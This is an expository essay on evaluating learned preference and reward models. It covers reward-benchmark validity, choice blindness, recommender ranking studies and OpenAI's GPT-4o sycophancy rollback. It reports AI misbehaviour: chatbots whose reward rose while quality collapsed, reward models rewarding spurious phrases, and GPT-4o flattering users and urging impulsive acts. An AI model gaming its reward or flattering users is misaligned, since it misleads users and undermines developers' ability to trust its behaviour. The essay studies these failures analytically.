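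The researchers measured the accuracy of ten reward models on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, and then optimised a chatbot with each one. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and how well its chatbot did by the "true" preferences was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for reinforcement learning without a penalty. In a straight-line fit, accuracy would account for about 57 and 41 per cent of the variation, respectively. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce chatbots of quite different quality. Accuracy was probably a better predictor here than it would usually be, because the ten models differed mainly in the amount of random noise in their labels, whereas reward models trained in different ways may also have different systematic faults.

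In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a much starker divergence. They compared two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that write out their reasons before choosing a reply and had almost identical benchmark scores. They used each to train the same smaller chatbot. With Qwen3-14B, the chatbot kept improving on tests of science, coding, following instructions and general conversation. With RRM-32B, its performance collapsed even though its reward kept rising.

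The written reasons suggested an explanation. In one example from Lai and colleagues, a user says a presentation went terribly, and the sympathetic reply is better. A reward model might choose that reply for its bullet points. The researchers had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, check the reasons behind correct verdicts against reference explanations.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, Qwen3-14B | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, RRM-32B |
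|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Across seven reward models, accuracy on these benchmarks correlated with the quality of the trained chatbot at only 0.22 to 0.38. The share of verdicts that were right for the right reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Much of this difference comes from the one collapse. For the other six models, the published figures give correlations of about 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Accuracy therefore predicted chatbot quality fairly well among the reward models that worked, but did not predict the one failure. The sample is also small, and the researchers trained four of the seven models themselves.

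Mathematics is a cleaner test, because a researcher can check a chatbot's answers without a stand-in for human judgement. In Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, a chatbot solved 66.9 per cent of a set of problems before reinforcement learning. It solved 67.8 per cent after training with a standard reward model that had an accuracy of 67.9 per cent, but only 48.0 per cent after training with a reward model of a different design that had an accuracy of 66.1 per cent. The reward models differed by less than 2 points in accuracy, while the share of problems solved differed by almost 20 points.

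*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' reasons for preferring one reply to another with a checklist of reasons written by human experts. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better reply about equally often, but o3-mini's reasons matched the experts' almost 50 per cent less. In one case, a user wanted advertisements of under 100 characters for a product called Tips. Both models rejected the reply that broke the limit and left out the name. o3 cited those faults, while o3-mini praised the other reply's emoji and layout. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict, but a tester can use them to decide which mistakes to look for.

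### Benchmarks for one person's preferences

Most benchmarks test whether a reward model can pick the reply that is better in general. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is meant to test whether reward models can tell what a particular user wants. It uses 2,830 questions from different users about the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of things the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, a language model wrote one reply that covered those things and another that avoided them.

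Human raters gave the first kind of reply an average of at least 4.84 out of 5 for meeting the user's wishes, and gave the second kind, the rejected replies, at most 1.49. The rejected replies also scored somewhat lower on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but those gaps were much smaller. The most accurate reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly 72 to 76 per cent of the time, depending on the subject.

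In the main test, the reward models were given no information about the user except the question. Their success therefore came from general human preferences or from the small differences in quality. Adding the user's past questions made them less accurate, perhaps because most had never been trained to use such information. They did better when a separate program first turned those questions into a list of likely wishes.

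Ma and colleagues then used six of the reward models to optimise a small chatbot, and had a larger language model judge its replies against each user's list. The ranking of the reward models on the benchmark correlated with the ranking of the results at 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two earlier personalised benchmarks. Each model's accuracy is fairly precise because it rests on hundreds of pairs, but with only six models, even a correlation of 0.37 could easily be chance. The researchers are therefore too generous in calling their benchmark a faithful predictor of results.

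### Better scores and social bias

A model can also score high on a benchmark and still have a fault that the benchmark does not cover. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared RewardBench scores with separate tests of social behaviour for 24 models. The RewardBench scores ranged from 47.8 to 95.0 and correlated at 0.80 with accuracy on questions about safety, moral norms and ethics that had marked answers.

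To test for stereotypes, the researchers gave each model a short text with two continuations, one that fitted a stereotype and one that went against it. Models with higher benchmark scores more often favoured the continuation that went against the stereotype when it was about race (a correlation of 0.56) or religion (0.52). For gender the correlation was −0.37, which was not statistically significant. Of 16 models built specifically as reward models, 12 clearly favoured gender stereotypes and none clearly favoured the opposite.

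Even the results for race and religion may be weak evidence about the benchmark. The correlations nearly disappeared among models built on the same family of language models, so a high score may mostly indicate that a model comes from a family that avoids these stereotypes. Overall bias scores can also mislead. One leading reward model looked almost neutral because its preference for stereotypes about gender and jobs nearly cancelled its preference against those about race and religion. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not train chatbots with these reward models, so they can't say how much of the bias would carry over.

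### What accuracy is still good for

There is a reasonable case for judging reward models by their accuracy. Accuracy is easy to measure, and every correlation reported above between it and the quality of the optimised chatbot is positive. A developer should normally choose a reward model that gets 90 per cent of pairs right over one that gets 60 per cent. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on a family of language models, likewise found RewardBench useful overall. But it also found that a higher score did not always lead to a better chatbot, and that a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more.

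The correlations are strongest when the reward models being compared differ widely or fail in ordinary ways. They are much less useful for choosing between two models that both score 74 per cent, and they cannot guarantee that a particular model is safe to optimise. Better measures may strengthen the correlations. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted results better when the test included more replies to each prompt. Shang and colleagues gave more weight to the ranking mistakes that would do most harm in training, which usually improved the correlation, though it sometimes remained weak.

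### Training a fresh system on the same reward

Another test is to freeze the learned reward function and use it to train a new agent from scratch. Researchers often learn a reward function while training an agent on it, and collect more human comparisons as the agent improves. That agent may behave well even if the reward function is right only about the situations it reached. A new agent starts by behaving randomly, so it passes through different situations.

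McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tried this with a simulated running robot whose true reward they knew. They varied the original agents' practice from 1 million to 8 million steps and kept the number of comparisons the same. With more practice, the original agents did better by the true reward, but new agents trained on the resulting reward functions did worse. This is probably because the comparisons from well-practised agents were almost all between good runs, so the reward functions contained little information about how to get from bad running to good.

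In a second experiment, an agent earned rewards for staying in one of two connected rooms. The original agents rarely left that room, so the learned reward could be badly wrong about the other one. Some new agents found a place there where the learned reward was falsely high, and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five separately trained reward functions solved the problem, because they seldom had the same large error in the same place. The original agents had done about equally well with one reward function or five, so their behaviour did not reveal the difference.

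A failed retraining is good evidence against a reward function if the same training method succeeds with the true reward. Otherwise, the new agent may have learned badly. Success is weaker evidence, because a wrong reward function can still produce a good policy. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward function that closely matched the true one in training but gave significantly different values once the researchers added a second goal to the scene. By luck, it still produced a good policy there.

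The length of training matters too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports tests of corrected reward functions in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. New agents trained on these functions did nearly as well as possible in all three. But the glucose agent's performance deteriorated with substantially more training than the researchers had used while making the corrections. A retraining test should therefore use at least as much optimisation as the final system will.

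### Changing something that should not matter

A tester can also change a feature that the person does not care about and see whether the score changes. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a method that rewrites the preferred reply in a pair, keeping its content but neutralising its formatting, wordiness or tone. It then measures how much the score gap between the two replies changes, and whether the rejected reply now scores higher. If it does, the reward model's original ranking depended on style.

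*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds a statistical test. Suppose a reward model's confidence that the preferred reply is better, calculated with the logistic rule, falls from 90 to 60 per cent when a user's question contains typing errors. The model still ranks the preferred reply first, so measuring accuracy would not reveal the problem. The researchers compare confidence before and after such a change across many pairs of replies. If the change had no systematic effect, rises and falls would be equally likely, so they randomly reverse the signs of the differences many times and count how often the average fall is at least as large as the real one. They reject a reward model only if the fall is statistically significant and larger than a limit the tester sets.

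Yang and colleagues added a meaningless phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", to 80 per cent of the preferred replies in a training set and 20 per cent of the rejected ones. They tested the reward models on pairs in which the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected replies. The standard model's accuracy was 59.2 per cent, compared with 70.6 per cent for the same design trained and tested without the phrase. A model they had designed to separate useful features from irrelevant ones lost only 1.7 points. The standard model had evidently learned to reward the phrase, so a chatbot optimised with it would have been rewarded for beginning every reply that way.

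These tests can pick out one fault without training a chatbot, but a reward model that gave every reply the same score would pass them, because irrelevant changes would never affect its score. The tester should therefore also vary something the person cares about, such as whether a recipe contains an ingredient they are allergic to, and check that the score changes.

The tester also needs to know which features are irrelevant, and calling a feature irrelevant is a claim about the person's preferences. Bullet points may add nothing for someone reading at a desk, but a cook following a recipe on a phone may want them. If the cook's reward model gives a lower score when the bullet points are removed, it may be right. The tester can't tell from the score alone, but the cook may be able to say whether the bullet points matter.

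## What people say about their own preferences

An assistant may learn to leave out bullet points when a cook wants them. If the cook then says "no, that is not what I want," this seems to be the most direct evidence possible that the assistant's model of the cook's preferences is wrong.

There are good reasons to believe what people say about their own preferences. They know what options they thought they had, and records of their choices leave this out. What people say can also be better evidence of their preferences than what they do. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, point out that temptation, social pressure and bargaining within families can push real choices away from preferences.

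People also have a right to decide many things for themselves. A man can send back a jacket even if he would have come to love it. The shop should accept the return because the choice is his, but having that right doesn't make him a reliable judge of what he would have loved.

When someone objects to a model's choice, it may also be unclear what the model got wrong. Suppose an assistant books a 6 a.m. flight because it is £40 cheaper, and the traveller refuses it. She may care less about money than the model estimated, or there may be no train to the airport at that hour. Asking her would probably reveal the reason, if people can explain their own choices.

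### People judging an AI's account of their values

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with an AI companion about their daily lives for about a month. A language model then used the chats to predict how each person would answer a standard 57-question survey of values on a six-point scale. The predictions exactly matched people's own answers 30.1 per cent of the time and came within one point 63.6 per cent of the time. Two sets of random answers, spread evenly over the scale, would be within one point of each other 44 per cent of the time.

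Each participant then saw two unlabelled charts of their values, one drawn from their own answers and one from the AI's predictions. Fifteen thought the chart from their own answers represented them better, and five preferred the AI's. One of the five realised that she had misread some of the questions. Another blamed a Korean habit of choosing answers near the middle of the scale. The five were rejecting their own earlier answers, so neither those answers nor their later choice of chart can be treated as final just because it came from them.

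Participants could also read the AI's reasons. One man had rated the importance of a secure and stable country at 5 out of 6, but the AI predicted 2 because he had never mentioned the subject. After reading this explanation, he agreed that he just didn't think about it. But people care about many things that never come up in casual conversation. Yun and colleagues treat his reaction as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily. Another participant, though, thought the AI had forced a connection when it inferred that he cared little about wealth, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab.

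In another test, participants rated how much AI-written answers sounded like them, without knowing how the AI produced each one. On questions they wrote themselves, answers based on their chats averaged 4.83 out of 6, while answers meant to express the opposite of their views averaged 2.27. Answers based on random values still averaged 3.70, and some participants said they gave these middling marks because the answers were pleasant and general. A person's agreement that something sounds like them is therefore weak evidence unless they also reject descriptions of somebody else.

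The participants were all in their twenties and were recruited through the researchers' own networks, so the 15-to-5 split may not hold for other people.

### Explaining a choice that was not made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time, and no more than 26 per cent including swaps they mentioned afterwards.

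The researchers called this choice blindness. Some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected woman had. Independent raters found explanations of swapped choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real ones. A few people instead described the woman they had originally picked, for example praising a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn.

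In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the experiment to the comparisons that train reward models. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, labelled it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to report 91 per cent of the 200 swaps. One person had chosen a reply that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The person then praised the swapped reply, which says that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate.

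Wu argues that such results cast doubt on the comparisons themselves. But the participants clicked on their preferred reply before the swap, so the result shows only that their explanations are a poor check on their clicks.

People may also notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran two computer versions of the experiment with 64 people, who reported a little over half of the swaps at the time. The researchers then told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. They picked out 135 of the 206 swaps they had not reported, or about 66 per cent. Their pupils had also widened, a sign of surprise, when the wrong picture appeared, even when they didn't report the swap. Some had assumed they pressed the wrong key, and others that the swaps were part of the experiment.

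The 66 per cent figure may be too high, because people who have learned about the swaps can work some of them out from their own tastes. It also combines very different results, 83 per cent for colour photographs and 29 per cent for faces, which Johansson and colleagues had used. But whether people report a swap clearly depends partly on trust and politeness. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

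A user's silence gives a preference model little support, whatever the reason for it. Suppose an assistant tells a user what they chose last week, and is wrong half the time. If the user objects to 13 per cent of the wrong statements and 1 per cent of the right ones, a statement has a 93 per cent chance of being wrong when the user objects to it, and still has a 47 per cent chance when the user says nothing.

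### Choosing and being happy

A person can also reject a model's answer because they have a different question in mind. Benjamin and colleagues asked 2,699 people about hypothetical decisions, such as whether to take a job that pays $80,000 and allows seven and a half hours of sleep or one that pays $140,000 and allows six. In most versions of the survey, people said both which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied with their lives.

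The two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time on average, but the rate ranged from well below 50 per cent to above 95 per cent depending on the decision, the people and the wording. People were systematically more likely to choose the option with more money than to say it would make them happier. Their choices also depended on whether an option would give them a sense of purpose, control over their lives, a happy family or social status, even after the researchers accounted for each person's own expected happiness. The two answers agreed least often in decisions modelled on ones students considered important in their own lives.

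Suppose a model recommends a $140,000 job to a woman, and she replies that it would make her miserable. The model could still be right about what she would choose, because she might take the job anyway to support her parents. But it would be wrong if its developer had claimed that it predicts her happiness.

The wording of the question also matters. In the 2012 study, people's choices followed expected life satisfaction more closely than expected happiness, though these choices were hypothetical and so are also a kind of self-report. *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2014) studied 561 medical students choosing where to train, and likewise found that trade-offs based on life satisfaction came closer to their choices than those based on happiness.

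### Different answers to the same question

People may answer the same question differently at different times. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise.

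In one difficult case, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and could work 10 hours a week after the transplant. The second would gain 20 years, could work 30 hours a week, and had waited two years longer. They also differed in weight and in how many elderly relatives depended on them. Across all sessions, 63 per cent of answers favoured the first patient.

Boerstler and colleagues report that people changed their answers to controversial cases around 10 to 18 per cent of the time. In the larger of their two studies, which analysed 52 people, participants departed from their own usual answer 12 to 14 per cent of the time on the three controversial pairs and under about 1 per cent of the time on the three easy ones. Few of these changes were accidental, because the program asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. Only five of the 52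 never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

Someone who gives their usual answer 86 per cent of the time will agree with their own earlier answer only 76 per cent of the time. If that person rejects a model's prediction once, the rejection is much stronger evidence against the prediction on an easy case than on a hard one, where they may accept the same prediction the next day.

People mostly switched their answers when the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact about the patients, then used those weights to score every patient. The closer the two patients' scores, the more often the person switched. The method may produce part of this pattern, since the researchers estimated the weights from the same people's choices, including the inconsistent ones.

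They also fitted a separate model to each session, and two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs of patients. Models of an imaginary person who followed one fixed rule agreed on only about 89 per cent, because 60 choices are too few to determine the rule. So roughly half of the disagreement would have appeared even if nobody had changed their mind.

Close comparisons matter in training reward models too. Wu reversed 30 per cent of the labels in a set of training comparisons. The reward model learned almost nothing when the reversed labels were for the closest comparisons, but it still learned most of what it could when they were for the clearest ones.

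### Preferences that no frame reverses

Economists have looked for a way to judge people's welfare from their choices when those choices depend on how the options are presented. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes counting one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Bernheim later explained that this defines a person's welfare by their choices, without trying to measure well-being or find an underlying goal.

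Suppose one student in the mug experiment would value a mug at $7.12 if he already had it and at $3.12 if he didn't. Whether or not he already has the mug, he prefers it to $2 and prefers $10 to it. If the offer is $5, he keeps the mug if he has one and takes the money if he doesn't, so the rule does not rank the mug against $5. Under this rule, a model that values his mug at $10 is wrong, but any value between $3.12 and $7.12 remains possible.

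An advantage of the rule is that its rankings cannot be circular. Suppose a woman chooses crisps over fruit, fruit over nuts, and nuts over crisps. She still has to pick one when offered all three. If she picks fruit, she has chosen it when crisps were available, so crisps no longer count as better than fruit. Picking crisps or nuts would break the circle at a different point.

The rule leaves a lot undecided. Joe takes whichever food is at the front of the counter, so the rule can't determine whether he should have cake or fruit. A single slip can also remove a ranking. Under this rule, someone who gives the kidney to the same patient 19 times out of 20 has no preference between the two patients, though most people would say they obviously do.

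The rule also never overrules a choice that a person always makes. The woman who wrongly thinks she is allergic to the fruit picks crisps however a shop arranges its shelves, so the rule counts crisps as better for her. Bernheim and Rangel allow refinements that leave out choices when there is good reason to distrust them. Her choice of crisps is easy to leave out, because she misunderstood what she was choosing. Deciding whether to count the cigarettes Maria smokes while craving one is much harder.

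Somebody also has to decide what counts as a frame. Bernheim and Rangel define a frame as a feature of the situation that may affect what people choose but that a planner choosing for them would treat as irrelevant. The position of the cake probably qualifies. But if being the last apple in the bowl is only a frame, the polite guest has no preference between apples and oranges, whereas if it is part of the option, he clearly prefers not to seem rude.

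People can also choose which frames to count in a way that serves their own interests. Suppose customers keep travel insurance when a website has already ticked the box for them, but go without it when the box is empty. A company that counts only the choices made with the box already ticked could claim that its customers prefer to be insured. If asked, most customers would presumably say that the tick shouldn't matter, but relying on their answers would mean using their reports to decide which of their choices count.

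Even consistent choices can misrepresent what a person wants if the person cares about being the one who chooses. In an example from *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Norma splits money equally with another person because she would feel responsible for an unfair division, but she would prefer that someone else decide to give her everything. A planner who copied her choice would split the money and get her preference wrong. The paper proposes combining choices with people's reports of their well-being to avoid such mistakes.

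### What slow choices show

Response times may help identify slips and close calls. People usually take longer to choose between options they value almost equally. In the kidney study, people were slower when they gave an answer that went against their usual choice. For the three controversial pairs, the median time was 8 seconds for these answers and 6 seconds for the usual ones.

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses this to deal with a weakness in inferring preferences from how often people choose something. Economists commonly assume that the utility gap between two options varies randomly around an average, and they try to infer which option the average favours. A woman who takes crisps over fruit seven times in ten may still have an average that favours fruit. If crisps lead by 1 on those seven occasions and fruit leads by 3 on the other three, the average gap is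 (7 × 1 − 3 × 3)/10 = −0.2. Another woman could have the same record with an average that favours crisps, because crisps lead by 3 on seven occasions and fruit leads by 1 on three.

Suppose both women take one second to choose when the gap is 3, and three seconds when it is 1.

| | Crisps within 2 seconds | Fruit within 2 seconds | Crisps within 4 seconds | Fruit within 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
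| Average favours fruit | 0% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Average favours crisps | 70% | 0% | 70% | 30% |

Let C(t) be the probability that a woman has chosen crisps by time t, and F(t) the probability that she has chosen fruit by then. The data reveal a preference for crisps if

C(t) ≥ F(t) for every t

and the inequality is strict at some t. The second woman meets this condition, but the first fails it at two seconds. The condition works because a fast choice indicates a large gap. If crisps are ahead at every time limit, then crisps lead by any given amount at least as often as fruit does, and so the average must favour crisps. The modeller doesn't have to assume anything about the shape of the random variation.

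Failing the condition doesn't prove the opposite. The first woman's times show that fruit, when it leads, leads by more than crisps do when they lead, but they don't show how much more. If fruit led by only 1.5, the average would still favour crisps.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues can infer more with stronger assumptions. If the random variation is symmetric, they can use response times to infer which option a person prefers in a pair the person has never faced. If the variation also has the same form for every pair, as in the logistic rule, they can predict how often the person will choose each option. They also prove that standard models in economics and psychology always produce data that meet their condition, so a clear failure in real data would count against those models.

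The method assumes that people choose faster when the gap is larger. Response times can therefore mislead when a ringing phone slows an easy choice or habit speeds up a hard one. Estimating C and F also requires many repetitions by the same person. The kidney study presented each pair at most 20 times, and its response times combine answers from different people, some of whom may be both slower and less consistent.

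The speed of a person's choice also can't correct a mistake or reveal whether they are trying to get what they want. The woman with the imagined allergy may reject fruit instantly, and Leo may grab his lottery ticket without hesitation whether he is rational or anti-rational.

### Finding out why someone said no

A quick, repeated objection might still be insincere. Social pressure can lead people to express preferences they don't hold, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. He argued that it helps explain why the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, since people who opposed their governments had hidden their opposition from one another.

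Suppose a meal-planning app infers from Daniel's lunches at work that he prefers meat to vegetarian food. When he sees its plan for the week, he says he doesn't want meat. The app may have been wrong all along, because the vegetarian dishes had usually sold out by the time he reached the canteen. He may have changed his mind last month after seeing a film about farming. Or he may have said it to please his vegetarian girlfriend, who was sitting next to him.

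| Why Daniel objected | Earlier lunches when both dishes were available | Private choices now |
|---|---|---|
| The app was always wrong | Vegetarian | Vegetarian |
| He changed his mind | Meat until last month | Vegetarian |
| He wanted to please his girlfriend | Meat | Meat |

A tester therefore needs old records that show what was on offer, and new choices that Daniel believes nobody else will see. Asking him again in a few weeks would help rule out a passing mood. The old records matter because vegetarian choices today could mean either that he has changed or that the app was always wrong. If he has changed, the app was right about him in the past and needs newer data. If the vegetarian dishes had sold out, the app needs a better account of his options.

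People's private choices don't always show what they want. Daniel might eat meat alone out of habit and sincerely wish he didn't. What he told his girlfriend would then be closer to what he wants on reflection. If someone asked him in private, he could say that he wishes he didn't eat meat, which would distinguish him from a man who is only trying to avoid conflict.

It may also be hard to give Daniel real privacy, because the app itself monitors him. In the study by Yun and colleagues, 17 of the 20 participants worried about companies using such technology to build profiles of their values. People with that worry have a reason to hide things from the system that models them. An anonymous survey could show how common such hiding is among users, but not whether Daniel does it.

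Showing people a model's account of their preferences can change those preferences. Wu cites experiments in which people who had accepted a swapped face carried the false preference into later choices. If the app tells Daniel that he loves steak and he agrees, it may have described his taste or helped to create it. The tester should therefore get Daniel's answer before showing him the app's, and keep a comparison group of people who never see the app's answers.

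## Evidence from recommender systems and chatbots in use

Most recommender systems learn from what people click, watch and buy, rather than by asking them what they want, as Daniel's meal-planning app could. A company can test such a system on far more choices than a laboratory could collect. But the company can improve its predictions for years without finding out whether users are glad they got what the system recommended.

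### The smart pantry

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. It always reorders the milk, and it sometimes introduces her to a food she turns out to like. But she can't resist Doritos when they are in front of her, so she used to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry replaces these with large bags and keeps ordering more. She eats them all, which confirms the pantry's predictions, even though this is far more Doritos than she wants to eat.

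Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the pantry's maker only wants her to enjoy the pantry in the long run, so that she will buy another or recommend it to friends. The maker wants to know what she likes, but the pantry learns what she will eat. They call this an inversion problem. The developer's goal depends on a mental state, but the data record only behaviour, so someone has to infer the mental state from the behaviour.

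Kleinberg and colleagues use "her preferences" to mean what she would choose if she chose more deliberately. Buying only small bags was a choice of that kind. Once the pantry restocks itself, she no longer makes that choice, so the new records contain less evidence than the old ones that she wants to eat fewer Doritos.

The same problem arises when developers train a program to imitate experts. Some studies suggest that radiologists make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A hospital wants their considered judgement, but a program trained on their diagnoses also learns to reproduce the errors they make when tired. It could score very well on held-out diagnoses, because tired radiologists made some of those too.

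### Why more records do not close the gap

Kleinberg and colleagues compare the developer to a submarine commander who has only sonar. Suppose an echo returns after two seconds. If sound travels through the water at 1,500 metres per second, the object is 1,500 metres away, but if it travels at 1,450, the object is 1,450 metres away. By sending more pulses, the commander can measure the delay more precisely but can't learn the speed. The commander gets the speed from physics, which relates it to the water's temperature, pressure and salinity.

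Likewise, ten more years of records would help the pantry predict how fast its owner will finish a bag of Doritos. But if an owner who enjoys every bag eats at the same rate as one who regrets it, the developer can only tell them apart with a choice model that allows for temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann proved the same ambiguity for Leo's lottery tickets, but Kleinberg and colleagues are more hopeful about it because they think psychology can supply much of the missing model.

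Their best evidence is an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. For white users in the United States, the news feed ranked posts by Black friends lower than posts by white friends, and for Black users it did the reverse. This remained true after the researchers controlled for users' interest in the posts. Users said they valued posts from both groups equally. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends did not show the same bias, apparently because people choose friends more carefully than they scroll. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

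A developer could compare quick behaviour with slower behaviour. Suppose people click on posts by friends from another group 30 per cent less often than on other posts, but comment on them only 15 per cent less often. Commenting takes more thought than clicking, so the gap might disappear if people deliberated fully, or it might level off at 10 per cent. Neither clicks nor comments are fully deliberate, so they can't show which would happen. The developer has to assume something about how the gap shrinks as people think more.

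A developer can also survey a small sample of users and learn how their answers relate to their behaviour. If 50-year-old pantry owners regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week and 18-year-old athletes don't, the pantry can apply that rule to similar owners it never surveyed. This works only if the survey answers reflect what people want better than their behaviour does.

More behavioural data can help if it records a new kind of behaviour. An owner who returns the pantry, or pays for a lock on the cupboard, has revealed something that her eating did not. But Kleinberg and colleagues are right that more of the same records won't help, and even a returned pantry needs interpreting, since she may have sent it back because it was noisy.

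A partial model can still be useful. People tend to click on the first few search results even when a better one is further down. Researchers measured this habit by tracking people's eye movements, and search engines could then give less credit to clicks on the top results.

### What Twitter users wanted to see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2023 test of whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. Twitter, now X, ranked tweets by predicting how each user would engage with them, such as whether the user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for two minutes.

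The researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter.

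Across all subjects, people slightly preferred the tweets the ranking selected, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary). But they valued the selected political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than the recent ones. The selected political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. The ranking favoured tweets hostile to the other political side, and the tweets it selected made readers feel worse about that side.

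Twitter's experiments found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. The model fitted to engagement therefore correctly predicted what would hold people's attention, but it was wrong about which political tweets they said they wanted. These effects are modest, and the result for tweets in general favours Twitter's ranked feed. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users overall, and the researchers examined their feeds at only one point in time.

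Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found a similar gap on X in the most recent comparable study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), which covered 715 American users. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), participants answered a standard survey about 19 values, such as humility and hedonism. The researchers then compared the values expressed in each person's "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts they chose, with those in their "For You" feed, which X's algorithm selects. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a person's values than posts that matched them.

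In Fast Company Middle East, the researchers attribute this to the difference between likes and replies. People usually respond to a post by liking it. They reply less, and often to posts that clash with their values. X's algorithm gives a reply much more weight than a like, so someone who argues with a post will get more posts of that kind.

Milli's participants judged the tweets directly, which is better evidence of what they wanted to see. A woman who values tolerance may still want to read an intolerant speech by her senator, so a post can clash with her values and still be welcome. But the finding about replies suggests a specific mistake in the choice model. X could test this by giving replies less weight for a random group of users and asking whether they like their feeds better.

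### The GPT-4o update

Chatbot users give more explicit feedback than people scrolling through a feed, since they can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The update was trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

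OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other training changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

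Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing measures such as their ratings and how much they used ChatGPT. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none specifically reported flattery, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company had to choose between the good results and the testers' impressions, and it released the update.

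The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In its later account, it said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B tests look good.

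A click could mislead if, for example, a man asks a chatbot whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant and it calls the plan brilliant. He may give the reply a thumbs-up that evening and regret the investment a year later, when he is unlikely to go back and change his rating. The A/B test had the same weakness because it used many of the same short-term measures. It could confirm that the training had produced replies people approved of, but not that their approval was a good guide to what they wanted.

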